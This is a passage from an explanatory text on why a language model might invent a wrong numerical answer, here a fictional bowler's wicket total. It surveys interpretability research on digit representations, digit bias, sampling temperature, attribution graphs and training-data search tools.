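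The change from 87 to 129 would also be slightly unusual because it adds a digit. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 375 wrong answers to questions with numerical answers from HaluEval, a collection of false statements by language models. Most of the wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones. However, HaluEval's makers induced errors on purpose, so spontaneous errors may follow a different pattern.

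### Splicing inside a single token

A model with one token for 129 chooses all three digits at once, but its evidence may still come in separate digits. In the simplest case, the logit is a sum of three parts:

$$z(129) = h_1 + t_2 + u_9$$

Here $h_1$ is the evidence for a 1 in the hundreds place, $t_2$ is the evidence for a 2 in the tens place, and $u_9$ is the evidence for a 9 at the end. These terms add as before, with digits in place of facts. Softmax turns sums into products, so the probability of the number is the product of the probabilities of its digits, as if the model had chosen them independently. If 2 and 3 have equal support in the tens place and 4 and 9 have equal support at the end, then 124, 129, 134 and 139 have the same logit, and each gets a quarter of the probability.

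The model can make 129 less likely only if it has some evidence for 124 and 139 as whole numbers. If that evidence adds $b$ to the logits of both, the probability of 129 falls to $1/(2 + 2e^{b})$. For $b = 2.2$ this is 5 percent, the same as for a model that writes separate digits and links them in 80 percent of cases.

Levy and Geva found evidence in the mistakes of Llama 3 8B that it represents digits separately, even though it has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. They gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, so the last digit was usually right. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. A model that calculated a single quantity with some noise would tend to miss by small amounts.

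They then looked for the digits in the activations, using probes that read each digit as a position on a circle. Other researchers found the same kind of circle in studies of addition. The probes recovered every digit of a number in 91 percent of cases in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B, which uses one token per digit. Probes for most other number bases were right at most about 20 percent of the time, and a probe for reading the whole value directly was right less than 1 percent of the time.

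To test whether the model uses these digits, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's position on its circle by half a turn. This should change the digit by 5, so that rotating the 7 makes it a 2 and the model answers 325. The model gave the exact number intended in 10 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Editing a single direction for size produced the intended number less than 1 percent of the time. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

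Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, made Llama 3 8B combine the digits of two different answers. They looked for neurons, the individual units of an MLP layer, whose activity depended on the digits in one particular place. They then ran the model on 347 + 231, which is 578, and on 261 + 512, which is 773. When they copied the activations of the last-digit neurons from the second sum into the first, the model answered 573. Llama 3 8B represents 578, 773 and 573 each as a single token.

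Across 200 pairs of additions, edits of this kind produced the intended combination of digits in 51 percent of cases for the last digit, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama 3 70B, at 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. Digits also stayed largely separate when a sum involved carrying. If the copied activations came from a sum whose last digits added up to more than 9, the model tended to change the last digit without adding 1 to the tens.

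The answer 573 is the same kind of splice that would turn 124 and 139 into 129. But it came from a deliberate edit to groups of neurons, and those groups were large. About 60 percent of the neurons in a typical layer belonged to one of them. Baeumel and colleagues studied only addition and subtraction, and they do not settle how the model combines the digits into one token. A model that retrieves a bowler's total may use different neurons, or may retrieve the number as a unit rather than digit by digit.

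They also tested Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. As the model worked out the first digit of a sum, many neurons depended on the hundreds and some on the tens, but they found none that depended on the last digits. Such a model may start writing a sum before it has worked out the last digit.

### Why the digits do not average

A model that averaged the totals 124 and 139 would get 131.5 and answer 131 or 132. Splicing can't produce either answer, because neither total ends in 1 or 2. The spliced number 129 is close to the average only because the two totals are close to each other. If Cole had taken 104 wickets and Marsh 199, the average would be 151.5, but splicing would give 109 or 194.

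Training also doesn't directly reward a model for predicting a number close to the correct one. As *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) explains, the standard loss treats numbers as unrelated labels. If the next token in the training text is 124 and a model gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to 125 or to 900.

Some researchers add a penalty that depends on how far the predicted digit is from the right one. One version of the *number token loss* averages the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each, and squares the difference between that average and the right digit. If the right digit is 4 and the model gives 4 and 9 a probability of 50% each, the average is 6.5 and the penalty is 6.25. If the model splits the probability evenly between 3 and 5, the average is exactly 4 and the penalty is zero, even though both digits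 are wrong. Other losses, including one that *DEL* (2026) describes, avoid this by penalising each wrong digit according to its distance from the right one.

Models can still estimate sizes, as the experiments with birth years and populations showed, and such an estimate could make a model more likely to produce numbers near 131.5.

### A preference for small digits

When the evidence leaves a digit open, the model may fall back on how common each digit is in general. *Benford's law* describes the first digits of many real collections of numbers, such as populations and financial records. The share of numbers that begin with the digit $d$ is

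$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

About 30 percent of numbers therefore begin with 1, but only 5.1 percent begin with 8 and 4.6 percent with 9.

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, counted the digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text, and found that their frequencies closely matched this pattern. They then built a test with more than 1,000 examples of each of seven kinds of calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, solving an equation or continuing a sequence. Each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers, so any imbalance in a model's answers had to come from the model.

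All six open models tested wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12 percent of the digits when it should have made up 10. The imbalance was stronger in the first wrong digit of each answer, and those digits closely followed Benford's law. In a simpler test, a Llama model had to double the last number in a list that ended with 1.81 and 8.26, but it took 1.81 as the last number.

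Shao and colleagues used the logit lens to trace the model's preference for certain digits. It emerged mainly in the final layers, where it followed the output of the MLP layers much more closely than that of the attention heads. How strongly the neurons favoured each digit had a correlation of 0.949 with that digit's frequency in the training text.

They then switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most strongly favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. On questions about roots of large numbers, the share of 1s among Mistral-7B's digits fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percent. Depending on the model and the task, between 0.2 and 5 percent of answers changed from wrong to right. Some right answers must also have become wrong, because overall accuracy changed by no more than about 1.4 percentage points in either direction. These neurons influence which digits a model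 writes, but they explain only a small part of its errors.

Shao and colleagues do not claim that the digit counts in the training data caused the bias, since they did not train models on text with different counts. Their models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

All of these tasks were calculations, so the results do not show that the same bias affects recalled facts. If it does, it would make 129 more likely than 87 at the first digit, where a 1 is about six times as common as an 8. But it would favour 124 and 139 just as much at that digit, and at the last digit it would favour 4 over 9. Its effect would also be hard to distinguish from that of knowing about cricket, because 111 of the whole numbers from 1 to 200 begin with 1.

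### Favourite numbers

Models also write some whole numbers more often than others. When someone asks for any number between 1 and 30, every number in the range is correct, so the choice shows which numbers the model tends to write when no fact favours one.

Ansari calculated these preferences directly from the models' probabilities instead of collecting thousands of replies. The study compared 15 base models with their post-trained, or *instruction-tuned*, versions. For the range from 1 to 30, tuning made the probabilities less even in all 15 pairs. The base version of one small Gemma model gave 17 a probability of 0.03, as an even spread would, while the tuned version gave it more than 0.999.

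Different models favoured different numbers after tuning. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. One Qwen model gave 17 a probability of 0.18 before tuning, but almost zero afterwards, and nearly always chose 15 instead. For the range from 1 to 100, the most common favourite among the tuned models was 42, but it came first in only 13 of 33 tests.

The tuned models almost never gave the lowest or highest number in the range, and for the range from 1 to 100 they hardly ever gave a multiple of 10. The base models gave round numbers about as often as chance would predict. If tuned models also avoid round numbers in factual guesses, a chatbot guessing a bowler's total would be more likely to answer 129 than 130, and a reader might take the exact figure as a sign of knowledge. Ansari did not test factual questions, though. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and nearly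 all the results come from a single English prompt for a random number.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, changed the number a model gives most often by altering a single neuron. When they set the neuron's activation to zero in Qwen3-4B and asked for a number between 1 and 40, the share of replies that were 17 rose from 0.02 to 0.77 on wordings they had not used to find the neuron. Similar edits in two related Qwen models raised the share from 0.00 to 0.69 and from 0.15 to 0.95. In Qwen3-4B, none of 100 randomly chosen neurons raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.003.

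Huang and Liu had selected the neuron partly for its effect on this same range. The edit also doesn't show that the neuron normally determines the choice. When they set its activation to the value it had under a different instruction, the model's answers on average barely moved towards the ones it gave under that instruction.

Their second experiment is relevant to how one digit leads to the next. When asked for an integer from 1 to 30, Qwen3-4B answered 17, which it writes as two tokens. Huang and Liu raised the activation of the same neuron just before the answer and removed the change before the model processed the answer's first digit. The model still wrote 1 first, but then wrote 5 instead of 7.

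In both runs, the text before the second digit was identical. The second digits differed because of the vectors the model had stored at the position before the answer, which attention heads in later layers could still read. Restoring the original vectors in just two layers brought back the answer 17. Putting the altered vectors from those two layers into the normal run was not enough to produce 15.

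So $P(9 \mid 12)$ can depend on more than the digits 12. Activations computed before the first digit may help the model complete a remembered number correctly, or may favour a last digit from a different number. Huang and Liu do not claim that the model represents the complete number in advance.

The switch from 17 to 15 was also unusual. Before the edit, the model gave 17 a probability of about 0.60 and 15 about 0.40, so a small change was enough to reverse their order. Huang and Liu chose this prompt because it was the only one of 199 measured conditions in which the most probable answer changed. When the prompt was reworded, the edit reduced the lead of 7 over 5 only from 10.9 to 10.6 on the logit scale, and the answer remained 17. They don't know why these models prefer 17, and they traced the effect across digits only in Qwen3-4B.

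### What temperature changes

The last influence on the number is a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The program divides every logit by the temperature $T$ before it applies softmax:

$$P_T(t) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

In the first invented table of logits, 129 has a probability of 0.38 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 this rises to 0.57, and at 2 it falls to 0.29. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. A lower temperature makes the answers more consistent, but more accurate only if the right answer was already the most probable.

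If a number takes several tokens, temperature acts on each one separately, as Ansari points out. This can change which number becomes more likely when the temperature is lowered. In the earlier example, the model gives 87 a probability of 0.30, 129 and 139 0.25 each, and 124 0.20. If each number is one token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of 87 to 0.35. If each digit is a token, the same change raises the probability that the first digit is 1 from 0.70 to 0.84. The probability of 87 falls to 0.16, and that of 129 rises to 0.39.

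Near ties between possible next tokens make a model's output at low temperatures less predictable than it seems. Ansari ran the same models on two machines that rounded their calculations differently. With greedy decoding, the two machines chose the same number in 117 of 125 comparisons. In the other eight, a tiny rounding difference changed the answer.

A chatbot that answers 129 every time at a very low temperature may therefore give 129 only slightly more probability than 124 or 87. To measure the difference, a researcher would have to read the probabilities directly or collect many answers at temperature 1.

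## What can be learned by looking inside the model

Suppose an investigator at the company that develops the chatbot wants to explain why it once answered "129" to the question about Hale. She has the model's weights, can read or change any activation, and can rerun the question as often as she likes.

### Recreating the answer

She first has to reproduce the reply. She needs the exact prompt, including any hidden instructions from the developer and the earlier messages in the chat, since a mention of Cole's 124 there could have shifted the answer. She also needs the right version of the weights, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the random seed, which is the number the program uses to generate its random draws. Even then, a tiny rounding difference can reverse a close choice, as Ansari found.

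If nobody saved the seed, she can still feed the saved text back into the model and read the probabilities at each step. They show how likely 129 was and what the alternatives were. The seed would only explain why this particular draw produced 129.

Take the earlier example of a model that writes one digit at a time and gives 87 a probability of 0.30, 129 and 139 0.25 each, and 124 0.20. The investigator would find three separate choices:

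| Step | Digit written | Main rival | Lead in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 (0.70) | 8 (0.30) | 0.85 |
| Second digit | 2 (0.64) | 3 (0.36) | 0.59 |
| Third digit | 9 (0.56) | 4 (0.44) | 0.22 |

The model went wrong at the first digit, where it favoured 1 over the correct 8. Whatever caused that would also have favoured 124 and 139, so it can't explain why the model wrote 129. A researcher needs to explain why the model favoured each of the three digits over the alternatives.

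Direct logit attribution would show which heads and MLP layers contributed most to each lead. Activation patching from a question about Cole would then help locate the difference between the two bowlers. She could start with whole layers at each token position, then try single heads within the layers that mattered. An attribution graph would suggest how the important parts affect one another. She could then test the resulting hypothesis by changing something and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

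### What each explanation predicts

A model could produce 129 by adding up partial evidence from several sources, estimating a rough size, summing 87 and 42 without writing out the addition, or combining digits from Cole's and Marsh's totals. In a real case, it could also have taken the figure from a namesake who did take 129 wickets. If the investigator could change one stored number and leave the rest alone, the result would depend on which explanation was correct.

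| Explanation | Change Hale's 42 to 31 | Change Marsh's 139 to 136 | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent sum | 118 | Still 129 | Other bowlers also get the sum of their two totals |
| Digit splice | Still 129 | 126 | 134 is about as probable as 129 |
| Rough estimate | Little change | Little change | 128 and 130 are about as probable as 129 |
| Added evidence | 129 may lose support | 129 may lose support | Removing any of several sources changes the answer |
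| Borrowed figure | Still 129 | Still 129 | The answer changes when the question identifies Hale more fully |

Replacing a number is a better test than deleting it. If she suppressed everything connected with the 42 and the model stopped answering 129, she would have learned little, because damage to any of the model's information about Hale might have had the same effect. If changing the 42 to 31 made the model answer 118, and changing it to 50 made it answer 137, the model would almost certainly be adding.

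The explanations also overlap. In the invented table of evidence, Hale's records favoured 129 partly because his two totals were assumed to support their sum. An answer of 118 would show that a sum contributed, but the sum might not have outweighed 87 without support from the county tallies.

A researcher would find it hard to change only one stored number. She could type a different one-day total into the question, but the model could then copy it from the prompt instead of recalling it. She could patch in activations from a bowler who took 31 one-day wickets, but these would also include the rest of his record. Editing a single direction has side effects too. When Heinzerling and Inui edited birth years, death years also changed. She would need to compare her edit with others of the same size that shouldn't affect the answer.

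### How an attribution graph works

To edit the 42, she first has to find the activations that represent it. Individual units in the MLP layers are a poor place to look because each responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units, so that each unit helps represent many concepts.

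Concepts interfere with one another when a model represents more of them than it has dimensions. In a plane, for example, two concepts can have directions at right angles, so a reading along one is unaffected by the other. With three concepts, evenly spaced directions are 120 degrees apart, and a concept with a strength of 1 also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two directions. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller, but there are many more concepts.

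Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get round this by building a *replacement model*. They train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output at layer $\ell$ is

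$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors they add at layer $\ell$. Training penalises both the error in $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the amount of feature activity. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is about 22 percent.

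A replacement model running by itself often departs from the original. For a small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' best version chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. (They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, to leave out the easy ones.)

So they make a corrected copy for each prompt they study. They add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and position, and fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The copy's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt.

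Holding these values fixed also makes the influences between features linear. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of these influences. Suppose a feature for numbers ending in 9 receives 1.4 from a feature for adding 7 and 2, 0.5 from features connected with Marsh, −0.2 from a feature for Cole's total and 0.6 from an error node. Its input is 2.3. Most of that comes from the addition, but about a quarter comes from a source that nobody can interpret.

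*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that these direct effects are exact for the corrected copy but leave out any effect a feature has on the attention weights.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the program prunes the graph. It takes the absolute sizes of the influences, scales them so that the inputs to each node sum to one, and puts them in a matrix $A$. The total influence of each node on every other is then

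$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

in which $A^2$ covers the paths of two steps, $A^3$ the paths of three, and so on. Nodes and connections with little influence on the output are dropped. For one prompt, heavier pruning cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55. Its *completeness score*, roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

Researchers then work out what the remaining features represent, mostly by reading texts in which each one is active, and group similar features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing takes longer.

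Testing is necessary because the corrected copy may reach the same output as the model by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 while Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Its last digit, 8, is what 9 plus 9 would give. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest. They warn against reading much into such matches. In the Hale case, an answer of 118 would likewise be convincing only if the investigator had predicted it and other edits followed the same rule.

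Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model. Predictions of edits' effects were reasonably accurate one layer later but much worse many layers later. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a further condition for trusting such tests, that training has prepared the model for the kind of altered state the edit creates. An edit that sets a feature to the opposite of its normal value may well not meet this condition.

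### How often the graphs help

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said the share was difficult to quantify and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is a judgement about one model and one team's choice of prompts, so the investigator can't assume a one-in-four chance of success with Hale.

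The biggest gap in the early graphs was that they didn't explain attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph showed that the earlier "Sally" had influenced the later one, but not why the attention heads had attended to it. The same gap would be serious in Hale's case. If a head copied his one-day total of 42 in answer to a question about first-class matches, the graph could show that the 42 influenced the answer, but not why the head had copied it.

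Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. The score that determines how much a head draws on an earlier position depends on the vectors at both positions. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} q_i\, k_j \left(f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

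Here $q_i$ and $f_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the current position, $k_j$ and $g_j$ are those of a feature at the earlier position, and $W_{QK}$ is the matrix the head uses to compare them. In the Sally example, the important heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the features for aunts' and uncles' names within the attention calculation, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

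Even the chosen examples were not fully explained. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the attention heads drew on the option that carried "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid part of how the model had identified the correct answer. The method also explains each position's score separately, although positions compete for a head's attention. An investigator might therefore learn why a head gave weight to the 42 but not why it gave too little to the 87.

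Others have since tried to make attention easier to trace. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate attribution graphs, now offers graphs with interpretable attention features for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* proposes another method, but reports that tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token are still lacking. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training a model further so that its attention becomes sparse. This could help researchers understand models in general, but the retrained model is different from the one that answered 129.

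The replacement models have also improved modestly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers. Compared with a fixed number per layer, this raised the completeness score by 0.008 and the *replacement score* by 0.04. The replacement score counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the grouping and description of features, which researchers had previously done by hand.

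A better score may not mean a better explanation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes between reproducing each layer's output and behaving like the original model when every layer is replaced at once. A technique can improve one measure and worsen another. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations described training a replacement model for GPT-2 to match the original's predictions more closely. It did, but its replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. None of these measures can be converted into an updated "quarter of prompts" estimate.

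Earlier graphs traced what produced an output token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) extends the method to trace what produces a probe's reading, which would be useful for testing a rough estimate. If a probe on Hale's name read "about 115", an investigator could look for the features that pushed the reading up or down, then check whether editing them changed the answer.

### Why one answer is hard to trace

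Suppose the model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 1,056 components. The digit 1's lead of 0.85 over the digit 8 might come from several hundred of these components, whose contributions total 6.00 in favour of the 1 and 5.15 against it. If no component contributed more than 0.1, the investigator would have to remove at least nine to reverse the order, and many different sets of nine would work. She could list every contribution exactly and still have no short explanation of where the 129 came from. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths at work in almost every prompt they studied. Many of the features involved were essential but uninformative, such as those that only make the model more likely to produce a number of some kind.

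The labels on features can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues could check every pair of two-digit numbers when they studied addition, yet they at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was specific to adding 6 and 9. In Hale's case, telling a silent sum from a digit splice could depend on the same distinction. A feature for adding 7 and 2 would be evidence of a silent sum, while a general feature for numbers ending in 9 would be consistent with either.

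Researchers using different tools may describe the same calculation differently, because a tool may impose its own structure on the numbers. Some researchers found that models add by combining positions on circles, but attribution graphs for addition show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the transcoders used to build these graphs can "shatter" a geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry.

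An inactive feature can matter as much as an active one. The early graphs left out inactive features by default, so they would not show the "can't answer" features that a familiar name had suppressed, or a feature for 87 that never became active. To find such features, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as the questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, and focused on features that were active in at least one of the two, including any that one prompt activates and the other suppresses. The investigator could do the same with Hale and a bowler whose total the model gets right, but she would have to choose the bowler, and her choice might affect which features she finds.

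Removing a component can also give the wrong impression of what it did. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of 129, but removing it makes a later head add an extra 0.4. The logit falls by only 0.1, so a researcher might conclude that the first head hardly mattered. Kamath and colleagues think they saw this kind of effect, often called *self-repair*, in the Sally example. They had to edit roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to change the answer. When they stopped the other heads from changing their attention, fewer than half as many edits were enough. Holding the other heads fixed therefore gives a cleaner measurement, but it shows what would happen in a model that couldn't respond to the change.

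If 129 takes several tokens, computation before the 1 may partly explain the 9. Huang and Liu's edit that turned 17 into 15 acted through vectors stored before the first digit. Lindsey and colleagues found a longer-range example in a rhyming couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "rabbit". Features for that word were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them there and strengthening features for "green" changed the last word, while the same edit at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. To explain Hale's total, the investigator would need a separate graph for each digit and would have to trace influences back through the positions before the answer.

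Even a good graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe these graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. A small change in the prompt can activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. If the fan had asked for Hale's "career tally" instead of his wickets, the model might have answered 129 using partly different features.

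### Is there a point of no return?

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) claims that a hallucination becomes inevitable at a particular layer, called the *commitment layer*. If this is right, an investigator could concentrate on the layers before it.

In one of their examples, a model read "I am at a concert. I see a bass. Is it a fish?" and answered yes. They combine several existing methods, including patching, to build a network of associations at each layer, with a strength for each association. They then calculate

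$$\text{DSS} = \frac{\text{total strength of the correct pathways}}{\text{total strength of all active pathways}}$$

where DSS stands for "distributional semantics strength". The error begins where the correct pathway starts to weaken and a wrong one appears. Next, the wrong pathway becomes stronger than the correct one. The commitment layer is where the score of the correct pathway has collapsed and the strength of the wrong one has settled. In an example with the Qwen 3 model, the wrong association appeared at layer 15 and the commitment came at layer 28.

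These measurements may describe how an error develops, but they don't establish that it can't be reversed. To show that, a researcher would have to restore the correct information after layer 28 and find that the answer stayed wrong. Copying in the entire final vector from another prompt that the model answers with the right token would make the model favour that token just as strongly here, so there is no layer after which every edit would fail. Without any edit, the prompt and the weights already determine all the logits before the first layer runs. Calling an error "inevitable" therefore has a clear meaning only for a stated range of edits, and Bhatia and colleagues themselves suggest the commitment layer as a target for corrections.

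They also found a correlation of −0.863 between models' average DSS and their hallucination rates. This fits their account, but it is unsurprising that models make more errors when wrong associations outweigh right ones, and a correlation can't identify a point of no return. They report higher faithfulness scores than competing methods, with 0.71 against 0.59 for the best single alternative on one benchmark. But part of that score depends on whether the explanation leads to the correct conclusion, which is a strange requirement for an explanation of why a model was wrong.

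Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the two kinds of pathway, and they call their account a testable hypothesis. It would be harder still to apply to Hale, because the score needs a list of correct and incorrect pathways, and it's unclear how to classify the association between Hale and 42, which is true but answers a different question. If the chatbot gives 129 a probability of 0.38 and samples its answers, no layer makes 129 inevitable, because 62 percent of draws give something else. The model also runs through all its layers three times to produce a number written as three tokens.

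### A kind of error and a single answer

Researchers can often explain or detect a type of error without being able to explain a particular case of it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used the structure of attribution graphs to predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning was correct. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) took a similar approach to answers based on retrieved documents, and found that correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs than answers unfaithful to the documents. Such a detector might flag the reply about Hale as probably wrong, but it would flag the reply for the same reasons if the number given were 119 or 141.

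Similarly, the findings about familiar names may explain why the model gave a number instead of declining, but not why it gave that particular number. The model's knowledge of cricket writing narrows the choice to a plausible range, and only facts about this prompt and this model can explain why it produced 129 rather than 124. Explaining the range still explains part of the answer, though it may not satisfy the fan who asked about the 129.

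To explain this one answer convincingly, she would need to show that changing the 42 changes the answer by the same amount and that changing Marsh's total does not change it. She would also need to show that control edits of the same size have little effect and that the pattern holds when she rewords the question. If every edit instead changes the probability of 129 slightly and none produces the predicted number, several sources could have contributed, with no single one responsible for the answer.

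Most people who receive such an answer can't look inside the model that gave it, because the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their models' weights. The library that Anthropic released with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) works on models whose weights are public. By August 2025, it covered a few small ones, such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, and users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. A cricket fan could ask one of these models the question about Hale and trace its reply. Even if that model also answered 129, the graph would show how that model produced the number, not how the chatbot did.

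## What can be learned by searching the training data

An investigator who has a copy of the training text can also search it for the words of the reply. If she has the weights too, she can estimate how the probability of 129 would have changed if the developer had left out a particular document or given it more weight.

### Finding the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches a model's whole training set in a few seconds. It works on the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool's index lists every position in this text, sorted by the words that follow it, so all the places where "took 129 wickets" appears are next to one another. A search finds them in about 40 steps for each part of the index.

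For each token of the reply, the program finds the longest run of text that starts there and appears word for word in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each remaining run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. These runs tend to be long and contain rare words. The program retrieves up to ten documents for each.

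The reply "Hale took 129 wickets for Northshire" has fewer than 20 tokens, so the program would keep only one run. If that run were "wickets for Northshire", the result would not show whether the number appears in the training data. The investigator would do better to search the index for the number directly.

In a longer reply, the program might keep both "took 129 wickets for", from another bowler's profile, and "wickets for Northshire", from a report about Cole. Because these overlap at "wickets for", it would highlight "took 129 wickets for Northshire" as a single match, although no document contains that phrase. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out this problem and describes a similar tool that merges runs only if the combined text appears in the data.

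### What a hit or a miss means

A search for "129 wickets" would probably return matches even if those pages had no particular effect on the answer about Hale. If the training data gave career totals for 20,000 bowlers, spread evenly from 1 to 200, about 100 of them would have taken exactly 129 wickets. The investigator should therefore search for 128 and 130 as well. If all three numbers are about equally common, the matches don't help explain why the model produced 129. If 129 is ten times as common as its neighbours, its frequency may have made that answer more likely.

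Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents their tool finds as causes of the reply or as citations for it. In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o judged the first document listed to be relevant in 63 percent of them. The matching words may also be in the less important parts of a reply. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same method on OLMo's answers to moral questions. About 86 percent of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1 percent in its decision, though the decision is much shorter. In Hale's case, the phrases around the 129 could match hundreds of documents while the number itself came from none of them.

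A miss is also hard to interpret, because a small change of wording breaks a verbatim match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method at ranking the true source. A search for "129 wickets" would similarly miss a cricket record that was abbreviated to "129 wkts", laid out in a table, or written with the number in words. A hit can also mislead if the developer filtered that page out before training.

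A better search would collect every document that mentions Hale. If there were sixty, she could read them all, including the tables, and say with some confidence whether any gives 129 as his total. She would also find the 87, the 42 and anyone else with his name, but she still wouldn't know which of these the model had used.

### Estimating a document's effect

A developer could measure the effect of one document by training the model twice, once with the document and once without it, but this costs far too much for a large model. *Influence functions*, a method from statistics, estimate the effect from a single trained model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights.

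Suppose that training counted the document $z_m$ slightly more than the others, by an amount $\epsilon$. The model's weights would then settle at

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $N$ is the number of documents, and $L(z_i,\theta)$ is the loss on the $i$-th document. The symbol $\arg\min$ means the value of $\theta$ that makes the total as small as possible. Let $f$ be the quantity to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability of 129. The influence of $z_m$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\epsilon$ rises from zero:

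$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$$

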